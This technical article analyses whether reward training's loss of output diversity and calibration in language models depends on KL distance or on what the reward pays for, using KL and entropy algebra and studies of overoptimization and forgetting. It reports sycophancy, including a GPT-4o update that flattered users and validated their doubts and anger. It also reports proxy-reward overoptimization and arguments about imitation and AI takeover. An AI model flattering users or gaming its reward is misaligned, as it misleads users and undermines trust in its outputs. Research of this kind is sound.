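# Loss of output diversity and calibration after reward training: distance moved versus what the reward aims at

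## Reward training and the claim that distance alone causes harm

Given some text, a language model assigns every token (a word or piece of a word) in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. For example, if "Paris" has probability 0.8 as the first token of a reply, and the marker that ends the reply has probability 0.5 after it, then the one-word answer "Paris" has probability 0.4. The model therefore defines a distribution over every answer it could give to a prompt, and someone who asks the same question ten times usually gets ten draws from that distribution. The wider the distribution, the more the answers vary. The distribution is well calibrated if the probability it gives each answer matches how often answers given that probability are right.

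Developers shape this distribution in stages, described in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026). Pretraining comes first and adjusts the model until it gives high probability to the next token across a huge collection of web text. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) does the same with a smaller set of example answers, so that the model replies to a question instead of merely continuing it. Both stages train the model to imitate existing text by raising that text's probability.

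Reward training updates a model on its own answers to prompts. A scoring procedure gives each answer a number, and the update makes high-scoring answers more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the number comes from a reward model, a second network trained on people's choices between pairs of answers. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), it comes from an automatic check, such as whether the final answer to a mathematics problem is correct. Tülu 3, an openly documented family of models, was trained on about a million SFT examples, then on about a million preference pairs, then with RLVR on roughly ten thousand prompts. Its preference stage used direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains on the pairs without a separate reward model.

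An example from Lambert shows the effect of this training. Given the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was", a pretrained Llama model names George W. Bush, then continues into Florida politics, gambling legislation and calendar trivia. Given the same words, Tülu 3 answers in two sentences and stops. For any training stage, the starting model, π0, is the model before that stage (papers also call it the reference policy or initial policy), and π is the model after it.

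### The objective, KL divergence and entropy

The standard objective for reward training has two terms. Training looks for the π that maximises

E[r] − β·KL(π‖π0)

Here E[r] is the average reward of answers drawn from π, KL(π‖π0) measures how far π has moved from π0, and β, the KL coefficient, sets how strongly that movement is penalized. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) traces the formula to optimal control theory, from which Ziegler and colleagues brought it to language models in 2019.

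KL divergence (KL for short) is an average, over the answers that π gives, of the log of the ratio between the two models' probabilities:

KL(π‖π0) = Σ π(y)·log[π(y)/π0(y)]

Suppose a question has two possible answers, yes and no, and the starting model gives each a probability of 0.5. After training, yes has 0.9 and no has 0.1. With natural logarithms, the KL is 0.9·log(1.8) + 0.1·log(0.2) = 0.368. It would be zero if the probabilities had not changed. The measure is not symmetric, since swapping the two models gives 0.511. It becomes very large when π gives substantial probability to an answer that has almost none under π0.

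Entropy measures how unpredictable a single distribution is: H(π) = −Σ π(y)·log π(y). The even split has an entropy of 0.693, the most that two outcomes allow. The 0.9/0.1 split has 0.325, and a model that always outputs yes has zero. Moving from the even split to the 0.9/0.1 split loses 0.368 of entropy, which equals the KL only because the starting model was evenly split. Researchers compute entropy per token or per whole answer, and the two figures can behave differently.

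The objective has an exact solution, which *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) derives in a few lines. Differentiate with respect to the probability of each answer, require the probabilities to sum to one, and what remains is

π*(y) ∝ π0(y)·exp(r(y)/β)

The optimal model is the starting model with each answer's probability multiplied by a factor that grows with its reward, then rescaled so the probabilities sum to 1. In the yes/no case, if yes earns a reward of 1, no earns 0, and β is about 0.455, the factor is 9 for yes and 1 for no, which gives the 0.9/0.1 split. That split scores 0.73 on the objective, compared with 0.50 for the starting model and 0.68 for always answering yes.

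Two answers with the same reward get the same factor, so they keep their original proportions. *Potential emergence in LLM agents* (2026) makes this point for classes of equally rewarded answers, and it holds even as β approaches zero. A reward that only separates right answers from wrong ones should therefore preserve the variety among the right answers, provided training reaches the optimum.

β is a setting, whereas KL is something one measures afterwards. Lambert, in *Lecture 10*, recounts that the first RLHF work on language models raised or lowered β during a run to hit a chosen KL, while many recent RLVR recipes set β to zero. At zero the objective contains no reference to the starting model at all. The model still ends up some distance from it, and that distance is what the claim at issue concerns.

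### What the reward pays for

The reward is the natural place to look for harm in this formula. On this view, a safety outcome depends on which answers earn a high score, and the distance moved only determines the size of the effect.

Sycophancy, a model's tendency to endorse what the user believes even when it is false, is the case that has been worked out in the most detail. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) uses the exact solution above to show that the rate of a behaviour rises if, among the starting model's own answers, the behaviour has a positive covariance with exp(r/β). For sycophancy, this means that agreeing answers must have a higher average exp(r/β) than correcting ones. In the paper's experiment, public reward models scored 64 agreeing and 64 correcting answers to each of a set of factual questions in which the user had suggested something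 wrong. The agreeing answers received the higher average score on roughly 30–40% of the questions.

The second experiment used best-of-N selection, which draws N answers and keeps the one with the highest reward, so a larger N means harder optimization. Raising N made the selected answers more sycophantic on questions where the reward favoured agreement and less sycophantic on the others. When ties in score are rare, the KL divergence of best-of-N from the original model depends almost entirely on N, so the answers moved about equally far on both groups of questions. Distance therefore cannot explain why sycophancy rose on one group and fell on the other.

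In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, that flattered users and validated their doubts and anger. OpenAI withdrew it within days. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) attributes this behavior partly to an added reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. In the company's early assessment, that reward helped weaken the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Because the update combined several changes, this is a diagnosis rather than the result of a controlled experiment.

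*Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 checkpoints from five model families on multiple-choice questions. Pretrained models already deferred to a claim placed in the prompt. The tendency to drop a correct answer after a bare "Are you sure?" arose largely after pretraining, but it was present after SFT, before any preference training. Preference training then reduced it in Tülu 3 and increased it in OLMo 2. The training recipe therefore affects sycophancy, but reward training alone does not explain it.

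The same checkpoints showed another change that did not depend on the recipe in this way. In every family, later training widened the log-probability gap between the model's first and second choices by a factor of about two to twenty, while accuracy mostly moved by a few points. The released models gave their chosen answer a median probability between 0.89 and 1.0, well above how often they were right. Yao and colleagues did not measure KL, and SFT contributed to the effect, so this is not evidence about reward training alone. Still, the pattern makes a distance claim attractive, because the content of a model's answers may depend on the reward while the narrowing of its distribution might come with any large move.

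### The distance claim at three strengths

The claim concerns the loss of output diversity and calibration. People can mean different things when they say these losses depend on distance, and evidence against one version of the claim may not count against another.

1. *The within-reward claim.* Under any one reward, the losses grow as KL grows. Runs with a fixed reward in which KL rises while diversity and calibration hold steady or improve would refute it.
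2. *The equal-distance claim.* At equal KL, the losses are equal whatever the reward. Two rewards that take the same starting model equally far, with clearly different losses, would refute it.
3. *The no-information claim.* The losses appear even when the reward carries no information, as when a fresh coin flip scores each answer. Random-reward training that leaves diversity and calibration intact would refute it. If the model has barely moved in such a run, however, the result says little against the other two versions.

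The within-reward claim is the most modest, since it allows the relationship between distance and loss to differ between rewards. Some of its support comes from experiments with the KL penalty. *Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning* (2025) finds that diversity declines continuously without the penalty, and that the penalty preserves some diversity but lowers training accuracy. Lambert reports a similar tradeoff from training a model to operate a computer terminal. A small penalty made collapse less severe but lowered the reward, and the final recipe left the penalty out.

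How good this tradeoff is depends heavily on the task. *Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR* (2026) trained a small model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, with six values of β from 0.001 to 0.3. On a task named PantryPlan, the strongest penalty gave a diversity score of 0.931, close to the starting model's 0.91, and at least one of eight attempts succeeded 82.5% of the time. On MathIR, the same β gave a diversity score of only 0.099, and at least one of eight attempts succeeded 20.7% of the time, against 81.6% for a rival method that rehearses correct solutions found earlier in training. Staying close to the starting model preserves variety on tasks where that model already had it. These comparisons vary β and do not plot loss against measured KL, so they are indirect evidence for a claim about distance.

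The closest analogy to the equal-distance claim is a result on forgetting. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, whose work Lambert summarises, trained models on new tasks by several forms of SFT and reinforcement learning and found that the loss of old skills followed a single function of KL, with an R² of 0.96. The training method affected forgetting only through the distance it produced. But forgetting is different from narrowing, and they measured KL in the other direction, KL(π0‖π), so the result shows only that a law of this form is possible.

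The no-information claim does not follow from the training objective. If a fresh coin flip sets the reward and β is positive, every answer has the same expected reward, the factor exp(r/β) cancels, and the optimal model is π0 itself. If β is zero, every distribution earns the same expected reward, so the objective neither moves the model nor pulls it back if it drifts. Any loss under random rewards must therefore come from the training procedure, either from chance in a finite number of samples or from the way a particular algorithm turns scores into updates. Such a loss would show that the harm does not require an informative reward, but not that all rewards do equal harm at equal distance.

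### The premises behind a safety conclusion

Five premises are needed to conclude from these claims that reward training is a safety problem because of how far it moves a model.

1. KL from the starting model measures how much optimization the model has undergone.
2. Moving in KL costs entropy.
3. Experiments on real models show the loss of diversity and calibration.
4. The loss survives a change of reward.
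5. The loss matters for safety.

KL compresses a whole change of behaviour into one number, so treating it as the amount of optimization is a substantial assumption. A larger KL also doesn't guarantee lower entropy. If the model in the yes/no example instead starts at 0.9 for yes and 0.1 for no, and the reward is 1 for no with the same β, the factor of 9 raises the probability of the rare answer and the optimal model is an even split. Its KL from the starting model is 0.511, and its entropy has risen from 0.325 to 0.693. The within-reward claim is therefore false as a statement about every conceivable reward. The version worth testing is about the rewards that developers use and the starting models they use them on.

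The claim that distance alone causes harm depends mostly on whether the loss of diversity and calibration persists when the reward changes. If it doesn't, experiments could still show a steady loss with distance for every reward tried so far, and the remedy might be a better reward. Whether the loss makes a model less safe is a separate question. A narrower model is also more predictable, so someone could accept every measurement and still doubt that the model is more dangerous.

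### Why this bears on imitation

Some researchers hold that imitation is a safer basis for advanced AI than reward. In *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, Cohen and Hutter (2025) argue that no human has ever gained total control over humanity, so a system that did would be a very poor imitation of a human, and training it to be indistinguishable from humans pushes it away from that outcome. Critics reply that a capable imitator might contain a goal-directed part that pursues its own ends. Cohen and Hutter answer six arguments, most of them of this kind, and find each implausible. Their case is based on what the training aims at and does not depend on how far it has moved the model.

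Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) argue in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* that using a KL penalty to keep a trained model close to its starting model is not enough to make it safe. The penalty can preserve safety the starting model already has, because if that model almost never does something terrible, a model that stays close to it in KL almost never will either. But the starting model only imitates the people one trusts, and an imitator that is unsure about an unfamiliar situation must give some probability to acts those people would never commit. If they take an action with probability zero and the imitator gives it one in a thousand, a trained model that copies the imitator exactly has a KL of zero from the imitator and an infinite KL from the people. Cohen and colleagues also prove that, in situations without precedent, a policy can earn nearly the maximum reward while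 staying at a small KL from an idealised imitator.

If distance alone causes the harm, imitation should cause it too, because SFT also moves a model away from its starting point. SFT may even move it further. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal found that, among the solutions to a new task, reinforcement learning tends to settle on ones closer to the starting model than SFT does. Someone who believed the equal-distance claim would then have a reason, on diversity and calibration at least, to prefer reward training to SFT for the same gain in skill. However, the two might narrow a model by different amounts even at the same distance. SFT penalises a model for giving too little probability to any of its example answers, whereas reward training with a KL penalty can concentrate probability on a few high-scoring answers with a smaller penalty. If the amounts do differ, the equal-distance claim does not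 extend to imitation, and KL alone is not enough to determine which kind of training is safer.

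## KL divergence as a measure of how hard a model has been optimized

The distance claim holds only if KL measures how much a model has been optimized, regardless of the reward or algorithm. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) makes the best-known case for using KL this way, in a study of what happens when training pushes a model too hard towards an imperfect reward.

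Gao and colleagues needed a ground truth, but human ratings were too expensive, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human raters. This "gold" model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, which they used to train smaller proxy reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimized language models against a proxy, either by reinforcement learning or by best-of-n selection, and tracked the gold score as the models moved away from their starting point.

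The gold score first rose and then fell. With d = √KL(π‖π0), these curves fitted it well:

Best-of-n: R = d·(a − b·d)

Reinforcement learning: R = d·(a − b·log d)

The coefficients a and b differ between the two methods. (Gao and colleagues write them α and β, but their β is not the KL coefficient.) The gold score peaks at d = a/(2b) for best-of-n and at d = exp(a/b − 1) for reinforcement learning, so a larger b makes it turn down sooner. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, a KL of about 6 nats (the unit when logarithms are natural). The formula then correctly predicted the results up to n = 60,000, about 10 nats.

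Within one algorithm, KL measured optimization well. Language models of 1.2 and 6 billion parameters reached their peak gold score at almost the same KL. When Gao and colleagues varied the KL penalty, the gold score depended only on the KL a run had reached. A penalty made the score level off earlier on the same curve, so its effect resembled stopping the run early, though they warn that this result could be sensitive to training settings. The within-reward claim predicts this pattern, but the evidence here is about answer quality, not diversity or calibration.

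The curve changed with the reward. Larger proxies had a smaller b, and proxies trained on more comparisons generally led to better gold scores. In this experiment, two models at the same KL could therefore differ in answer quality because one had learned from a better reward.

The curve also changed with the algorithm. Reinforcement learning needed far more KL than best-of-n, both to raise the gold score and to lower it again. The two methods looked more alike when Gao and colleagues plotted the gold score against the proxy score rather than KL. They concluded that KL is not a fair way to compare the amount of optimization across algorithms, and gave two reasons.

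Some changes raise KL without changing the reward. Suppose a model opens half its answers with "Sure" and half with "Certainly", and training makes it always use "Sure". The KL is log 2, or 0.69 nats, even if both openings get the same reward. A well-targeted change can also alter behaviour a great deal while adding little KL. Suppose one prompt in a thousand asks for help with a crime, and the model goes from complying 1% of the time to always complying. If nothing else about its answers changes, the KL on that prompt is log 100, or 4.6 nats. Averaged over all prompts, it is 0.0046 nats, less than a hundredth of the KL from the change of greeting.

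### The KL of best-of-n selection

For best-of-n, the KL follows from a short calculation. Assume that each answer has a fixed score, that no two answers tie, and that each single answer is improbable. Let u be the share of the starting model's probability that lies on lower-scoring answers. For an ordinary draw from π0, u is uniform between 0 and 1. The best of n draws falls below a given u only if all n do, which has probability uⁿ, so its density is n·uⁿ⁻¹. Because the density under π0 is 1, n·uⁿ⁻¹ is also the ratio π/π0. KL is the average log of that ratio over the selected answers, for which log u averages −1/n:

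KL(π‖π0) = log n + (n − 1)·E[log u] = log n − (n − 1)/n

For n = 16 this gives 2.77 − 0.94, or about 1.84 nats.

The formula does not include the reward, so selecting the most polite of 16 answers moves the model as far as selecting the longest of 16. KL divergence here measures the amount of selection but not what the selection was for, which is why distance could not explain the sycophancy results of Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia.

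When answers tie, the formula is only an upper bound, as *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (2024) states. On the evenly split yes/no question with a reward for yes, best-of-16 gives yes almost every time, but the KL is only 0.69 nats because the probability of yes can at most double, from 0.5 to 1. *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) derives a different bound, the average of log[(1 − (1 − ε)ⁿ)/ε], where ε is the probability the starting model gave the selected answer. At ε = 0.5 and n = 16 this is 0.69, and for very improbable answers it approaches log n.

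The assumption of a fixed score also matters. If every draw received a fresh random score, the "best" of 16 would be an ordinary draw from π0, and the KL would be zero however large n was, so it would not reflect the amount of sampling.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, explain why √KL appears in these curves at all. They assume that the true quality of answers is normally distributed with standard deviation σ, and that the starting model chooses without regard to quality. An inequality from information theory then limits the gain in quality at a KL of K to

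K/t + t·σ²/2

for every positive t. The tightest limit comes from t = √(2K)/σ, which gives σ·√(2K). At the 1.84 nats of best-of-16 the ceiling is 1.92σ. The best of 16 normal draws averages about 1.77σ, so selection with a perfect reward comes close to it.

An imperfect reward imposes another ceiling, σ·√(2·log(1 + 2pM)), where M is the number of comparisons in the preference data and p is the share of possible answers that are relevant to a given prompt. Past a KL of roughly log(pM), the proxy score can keep rising but the guarantee on true quality does not. Aouad and colleagues tested how the ceiling depends on data, using a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies trained on 600 to 300,000 comparisons. The peak gold score grew in line with √(log M), with an R² between 0.947 and 0.992 across proxy sizes, noisy and clean labels, and two optimization methods. Both methods select or reweight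 answers from a fixed model, so the test did not include reinforcement learning. On this account, the distance moved limits how much a model can improve, and the information in the reward determines how much of that improvement is available.

### Two directions and two units

KL(π‖π0) averages over the trained model's answers, while KL(π0‖π) averages over the starting model's, so KL(π0‖π) is large when the trained model almost never gives some of the starting model's answers. Suppose the starting model gives four answers with equal probability, and training cuts the probability of one to one in a million and splits the rest equally among the other three. Then KL(π‖π0) is 0.29 nats and KL(π0‖π) is 2.89 nats. For best-of-n without ties, KL(π0‖π) is n − 1 − log n, which is 12.2 nats at n = 16, compared with 1.84 nats for KL(π‖π0).

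The penalty in the standard objective limits KL(π‖π0), and Gao and colleagues plotted the same direction. But when the trained model stops giving an answer that the original model gave, KL(π0‖π) increases much more than KL(π‖π0), so a law about lost diversity might need to use KL(π0‖π) instead.

KL figures from two experiments are comparable only if both are per token or both are for whole answers. *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization* (2026) gives the KL of a whole answer as its length times the mean KL per token, so a shift of 0.01 nats per token is 5 nats over a 500-token answer. Even when both experiments report whole-answer KL, a task with long answers will tend to produce larger values.

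### Forgetting as a function of KL

The best evidence that the distance a model moves in training predicts what it loses is still a result on forgetting. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on mathematics, science questions or tool use, and tested it on unrelated benchmarks. They compared SFT with reinforcement learning that gave a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, with no KL penalty.

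Training language models to convergence takes a lot of compute, so Shenfeld and colleagues also built a toy task, on which they made about 500 runs per method. A small network sees a handwritten digit and must name any digit of the same parity. For a 4, the answers 0, 2, 4, 6 and 8 are all correct, so many different output distributions solve the task perfectly. The network had earlier also learned to classify pictures of clothing, and they measured forgetting by how much worse it became at this.

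In the toy task, forgetting followed the same curve against KL(π0‖π), measured on the digit task, whether the model was trained with reinforcement learning or with SFT on either of two arbitrary choices of correct label. A quadratic fit to these runs had an R² of 0.96. KL in the other direction predicted forgetting almost as well, with an R² of 0.93, but measures of how far the network's weights had moved reached only 0.34 to 0.58. In the language models, the R² for KL(π0‖π) was lower, at 0.71, which Shenfeld and colleagues attribute to noise in the estimates of KL and accuracy.

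Shenfeld and colleagues used an "oracle" test to check whether reinforcement learning forgets less because it moves the network less or for some other reason. They worked out which perfectly accurate labels would keep the network closest to its starting point. These labels follow the network's own initial probabilities, with the wrong-parity digits removed and the rest rescaled. SFT on the oracle labels caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning did. SFT on the outputs of a network trained by reinforcement learning also matched that network's trade-off between learning and forgetting. In the toy task, then, the training method seems to matter only through the distribution it leads to.

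This is good evidence about methods but weaker evidence about rewards, because every reinforcement learning run rewarded correct answers. The experiment doesn't show that runs that rewarded something else, such as flattery, would lie on the same curve.

The mathematics does not guarantee such a curve either. *TMS* (2026) proves that the average score on a task, on a scale from 0 to 1, can change by at most the average of √(2·KL(π‖π0)). This bound applies only when KL and the score are measured on the same prompts, but Shenfeld and colleagues measured KL on the new task and forgetting on other tasks. Once KL reaches 0.5 nats, the bound also becomes uninformative, because it allows the score to change by its full range. The forgetting law is therefore an observed pattern, and how much weight it deserves depends on whether it holds in other settings.

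### Attempts to repeat the result

*Retaining by Doing* (Chen, Razin and colleagues, 2026) supports the broad trend more than the single curve. It compared two kinds of SFT with GRPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm that scores each answer relative to others sampled for the same prompt. GRPO had both the smallest KL and the least forgetting on each task. But across two small models, three tasks and all the methods, the correlation between KL(π0‖π) and forgetting was only 0.52.

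Some of that weakness may come from pooling tasks whose answers differ in length. Comparing the two kinds of SFT avoids this problem. When the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model learned general-knowledge questions from its own correct answers, its KL was 3.0 and it lost 14.0 points on other tasks. When it learned from a larger model's answers, its KL was 9.2 but it lost only 11.9 points. A 1-billion-parameter Llama model also lost less at the higher KL, dropping 34.6 points at a KL of 39.3 and 28.9 points at 48.4. Chen and colleagues estimated KL from only 100 examples, so small differences deserve little weight, but a threefold increase in KL with a smaller loss is hard to reconcile with a strict law.

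In *Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities*, Padmanabhan, Gul and Goyal (2026) measured how KL correlated with the loss of instruction-following and mathematical skill in models that were learning new facts from documents. On synthetic news articles, the correlations were positive, from 0.22 to 0.54. On biomedical texts, they ranged from −0.55 to 0.39, and three of the four were negative. Each correlation comes from a handful of runs, too few to establish a negative relationship, and none of the runs used a reward. Still, the results don't show a single relationship that holds across domains.

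In *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting*, Rojas Nunez, Sawant and colleagues (2026) trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on science questions by SFT, then continued from that model with reinforcement learning. The final model was further from the original in KL(π0‖π) than the SFT model was, yet it had forgotten less. It also kept about 68% of the attention heads (components that pass information between tokens) that the original model relied on for the task, compared with 52% after SFT. This result does not directly contradict Shenfeld and colleagues, because it comes from a single model and uses KL measured on the old tasks. But it does show that a model can move further from its starting point while recovering some of what it had lost.

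*Post-Training is About States, Not Tokens* (2026) found a similar result using maximum mean discrepancy instead of KL. This measure compares two sets of samples by their average features. A model trained with aggressive SFT and a model distilled from it on the student's own outputs had drifted nearly the same distance (0.01093 and 0.01092), but the SFT model kept 83% of its earlier performance and the distilled model kept 95%. The experiment was small, but it compared two models at nearly equal distance, which most of this literature does not do.

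Some researchers already assume the law holds. *Denser ≠ Better* (2026), for example, uses it to derive how much a particular training method should forget, but this derivation adds no evidence for the law itself. The studies that tested the law suggest that KL is a useful rough predictor of forgetting but can fail when the data or the training method changes.

### Why equal β does not mean equal KL

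Even in theory, an experimenter cannot compare two rewards at the same distance just by giving both runs the same β. In the exact solution, the factor exp(r/β) depends on the size of the reward as well as on β, and its effect depends on where the model started. The table applies that solution to the yes/no question with β fixed at 0.455 and a reward of zero for no.

| Starting probability of yes | Reward for yes | Final probability of yes | KL(π‖π0), nats |
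|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 1 | 0.988 | 0.066 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.9 | 0.368 |
| 0.1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.511 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0.988 | 0.627 |

Doubling the reward has the same effect as halving β. The models in two of the rows end at the same distribution, although one moved more than nine times as far in KL divergence.

Real training also rarely reaches the optimum, so the KL depends on the learning rate, the number of steps and the algorithm. Gao and colleagues found that KL grew roughly with the square of the number of steps when there was no penalty. Their algorithm, proximal policy optimization (PPO), limits how far each update can move the model from its recent version, which slows the growth in KL even when β is zero. Training with β at zero therefore need not move a model far. Shenfeld and colleagues used no penalty in their reinforcement learning runs, and their models still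 stayed closer to the starting model than they did with SFT.

Runs with the same β can also end at very different KLs. Chen and colleagues used a β of 0.05 for GRPO in their main experiments, and KL(π0‖π) ranged from 0.4, for the small Qwen model on general-knowledge questions, to 70.6, for the small Llama model on an arithmetic puzzle. Part of this range may arise because the penalty acts on KL in the other direction, KL(π‖π0), and because answer length differs between tasks. Even so, comparing rewards at a shared β does little to test the equal-distance claim unless the experimenters also report the KL each run reached.

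## Why the same KL can cost much entropy or little

If the equal-distance claim is right, two rewards matched at the same measured KL should cause equal losses. A few lines of algebra can test this for entropy, because KL and entropy contain the same logarithms. Entropy rose with KL in the yes/no example, and the algebra shows what determines whether it rises or falls.

### Entropy loss in terms of distance

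The surprisal of an answer y is −log π0(y), where π0(y) is the answer's probability under the starting model. This section mostly uses bits, the unit for base-2 logarithms (one bit is 0.693 nats). An answer with probability one half has a surprisal of 1 bit, and one with probability one eighth has a surprisal of 3 bits. The starting model's entropy, H(π0), is the average surprisal of its own answers.

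Splitting the logarithm in the definition of KL gives

KL(π‖π0) = Σ π(y)·log π(y) − Σ π(y)·log π0(y) = −H(π) + E_π(−log π0)

*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) states the same identity as a lemma. Solve it for H(π), subtract the result from H(π0), and the loss of entropy is

H(π0) − H(π) = KL(π‖π0) − [E_π(−log π0) − H(π0)]

The entropy lost equals the KL from the starting model minus the rise in the outputs' average surprisal under that model. If training moves probability towards answers that were already likely, average surprisal falls, so the entropy loss is larger than the KL. The loss is smaller than the KL if training moves probability towards unlikely answers, and entropy can even rise.

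For example, a starting model whose four possible outputs have probabilities 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8 has an entropy of 1.75 bits.

| Distribution after training | KL(π‖π0), bits | Average surprisal, bits | Entropy, bits | Entropy lost, bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only the first output | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1.75 |
| All but the first (1/2, 1/4, 1/4) | 1 | 2.5 | 1.5 | 0.25 |
| Uniform over all four | 0.25 | 2.25 | 2 | −0.25 |
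| Only the last output | 3 | 3 | 0 | 1.75 |

Keeping only the first output and excluding only the first output both move the model 1 bit of KL from the starting distribution, but keeping only the first loses seven times as much entropy. The uniform distribution is a quarter of a bit of KL from the start and has a quarter of a bit more entropy. A model that always gives the last output is three times as far from the start as one that always gives the first, but both have lost the same amount of entropy.

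The standard objective can produce all of these distributions. A reward of 1 for the first output and 0 for the rest gives the top row as β approaches zero. Swapping those rewards gives the second row. The uniform distribution is the optimum at β = 1 when the reward for each output is its surprisal in nats.

The starting model gives the first output exactly half its probability, so by symmetry the optimal models for the two opposite rewards are equally far from it at every β. At the β of 0.455 used in the yes/no example, both have moved 0.53 bits. The reward for the first output has lowered entropy by 1.13 bits, while the reverse reward has raised it by 0.07 bits. The equal-distance claim is therefore false for entropy if it is meant to cover all rewards.

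The reverse reward also complicates the within-reward claim. As β falls, entropy first rises to a peak 0.19 bits above its starting value, at a KL of 0.17 bits. It then falls, ending 0.25 bits below the starting value at a KL of 1 bit. Someone who measured only the decline would see entropy fall steadily with distance and might conclude that distance caused the loss.

RLVR is a practical example of this. With β close to zero, the optimal model drops the wrong answers and rescales the probabilities of the correct ones. Its KL from the starting model is −log s, where s is the starting model's success rate. If the starting model was right a quarter of the time, the KL is 2 bits, whether there is one correct answer or a thousand. But the final entropy depends on how widely the starting model spread its probability over the correct answers.

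### A distance term and a target term

The same split works at every strength of optimization. If λ = 1/β, the optimal model is π ∝ π0·exp(λr), and a larger λ means a weaker penalty. The log of the normalising sum is A(λ) = log Σ π0(y)·exp(λr(y)). Its first derivative is the average reward, E[r], and its second is the variance of the reward, Var(r), both taken over the model's answers at that λ.

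Since log(π/π0) = λr − A, the KL is λ·E[r] − A. Its derivative is E[r] + λ·Var(r) − E[r], and so

dKL/dλ = λ·Var(r)

*Universal Bounds for Self-Normalized Kullback-Leibler Estimation* (2026) and *Trust Region Q Adjoint Matching* (2026) both derive this result. A variance is never negative, so the optimal model never gets closer to the starting model as the penalty weakens. It stops moving once all its remaining answers have the same reward.

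For the entropy, one more fact is needed: as λ grows, the average of any quantity over the model's answers changes at a rate equal to its covariance with the reward. Average surprisal therefore changes at the rate −Cov(r, log π0). Entropy is average surprisal minus KL, which gives

dH/dλ = −Cov(r, log π0) − λ·Var(r)

The distance term, λ·Var(r), removes one unit of entropy for each unit of KL, whatever the reward is for. The target term, the covariance, is positive when likelier answers tend to get higher rewards, which adds to the entropy loss, and negative when rarer answers do, which offsets it.

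*Token-Level Policy Optimization* (2026) gives a closely related formula for a single step of natural policy gradient, an update that corrects for how the model's parameters map onto probabilities. The step changes entropy by approximately −(1/β)·Cov(log π, r), which uses the current model π in place of the starting model π0. The two formulas agree because log π at the optimum equals log π0 plus λr minus a constant, so its covariance with r already includes the distance term.

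For a reward of 1 or 0 the derivative can be added up exactly:

entropy lost = KL + (rise in success rate) × (mean log π0 of correct answers − mean log π0 of wrong ones)

One mean is over the starting model's correct answers and the other is over its wrong answers. In the four-output example at β = 0.455, the success rate rises by 0.4 and the means differ by 1.5 bits, so the target term is 0.6 bits. Adding it to the KL of 0.53 bits gives the entropy loss of 1.13 bits. Subtracting it from the KL gives −0.07, which is the entropy gain of 0.07 bits.

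With long answers, the target term can easily be larger than the KL. Suppose training takes a model from 20% to 80% correct, and correct answers started with an average log-probability 10 nats lower than wrong ones. The KL is only 0.83 nats, but the target term is −6, so the entropy of whole answers rises by about 5.2 nats. If correct answers had instead started 10 nats higher than wrong ones, the entropy would fall by about 6.8 nats. A 10-nat gap is quite possible because an answer's log-probability tends to fall with length. A reward that favours long answers can therefore raise the entropy of whole answers while each token becomes more predictable.

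The target term also dominates early in training. Near the starting point, KL grows with the square of λ while the target term grows with λ itself, so to a first approximation the entropy lost is

ρ·s·√(2·KL)

where ρ is the correlation between reward and log π0, and s is the standard deviation of log π0 in nats. At a KL of 0.01 nats, the reward for the first of the four outputs has already cost 0.083 nats of entropy, eight times the distance. The reverse reward has added 0.063. If researchers plot entropy against KL for a single reward, they could find a smooth curve and still be looking mainly at an effect of the target.

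### When equal distance does mean equal loss

If the reward is statistically independent of log π0 under the starting model, it stays independent at every λ, so the target term is zero and the entropy lost equals the KL exactly. Zero correlation at the start is not enough, because the covariance can change as the model moves.

A model with six outputs satisfies this condition if two outputs have probability 1/4 each, four have probability 1/8 each, and the reward goes to one output of probability 1/4 and two of probability 1/8. The rewarded and unrewarded halves then contain the same mix of likely and unlikely outputs. As β approaches zero, the trained model's KL divergence from the original approaches 1 bit, and its entropy falls from 2.5 bits toward 1.5.

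If the starting model is evenly split, as in the first yes/no example, log π0 is the same for all answers, so the condition holds for every reward. Dymetman (2026), in *Exponential families from a single KL identity*, writes this case as KL = log k − H, where k is the number of outputs, all equally likely under the starting model. Language models are far from evenly split, so whether the equal-distance claim approximately holds for them depends on how developers' rewards relate to likelihood.

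In human preference data, preference seems to rise with an answer's likelihood under the pretrained model. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) cites 2025 work by Zhang and colleagues in which annotators tended to favour answers that a pretrained model gave a higher likelihood, even among answers matched on correctness. Zhang and colleagues call this typicality bias. A perfectly estimated reward model would reproduce it, so collecting more comparisons would not remove it. Language models acting as judges may have a similar bias. *Is the Judge Its Twin?* (2026) reports evidence that their apparent preference for their own writing is a preference for text they can easily predict.

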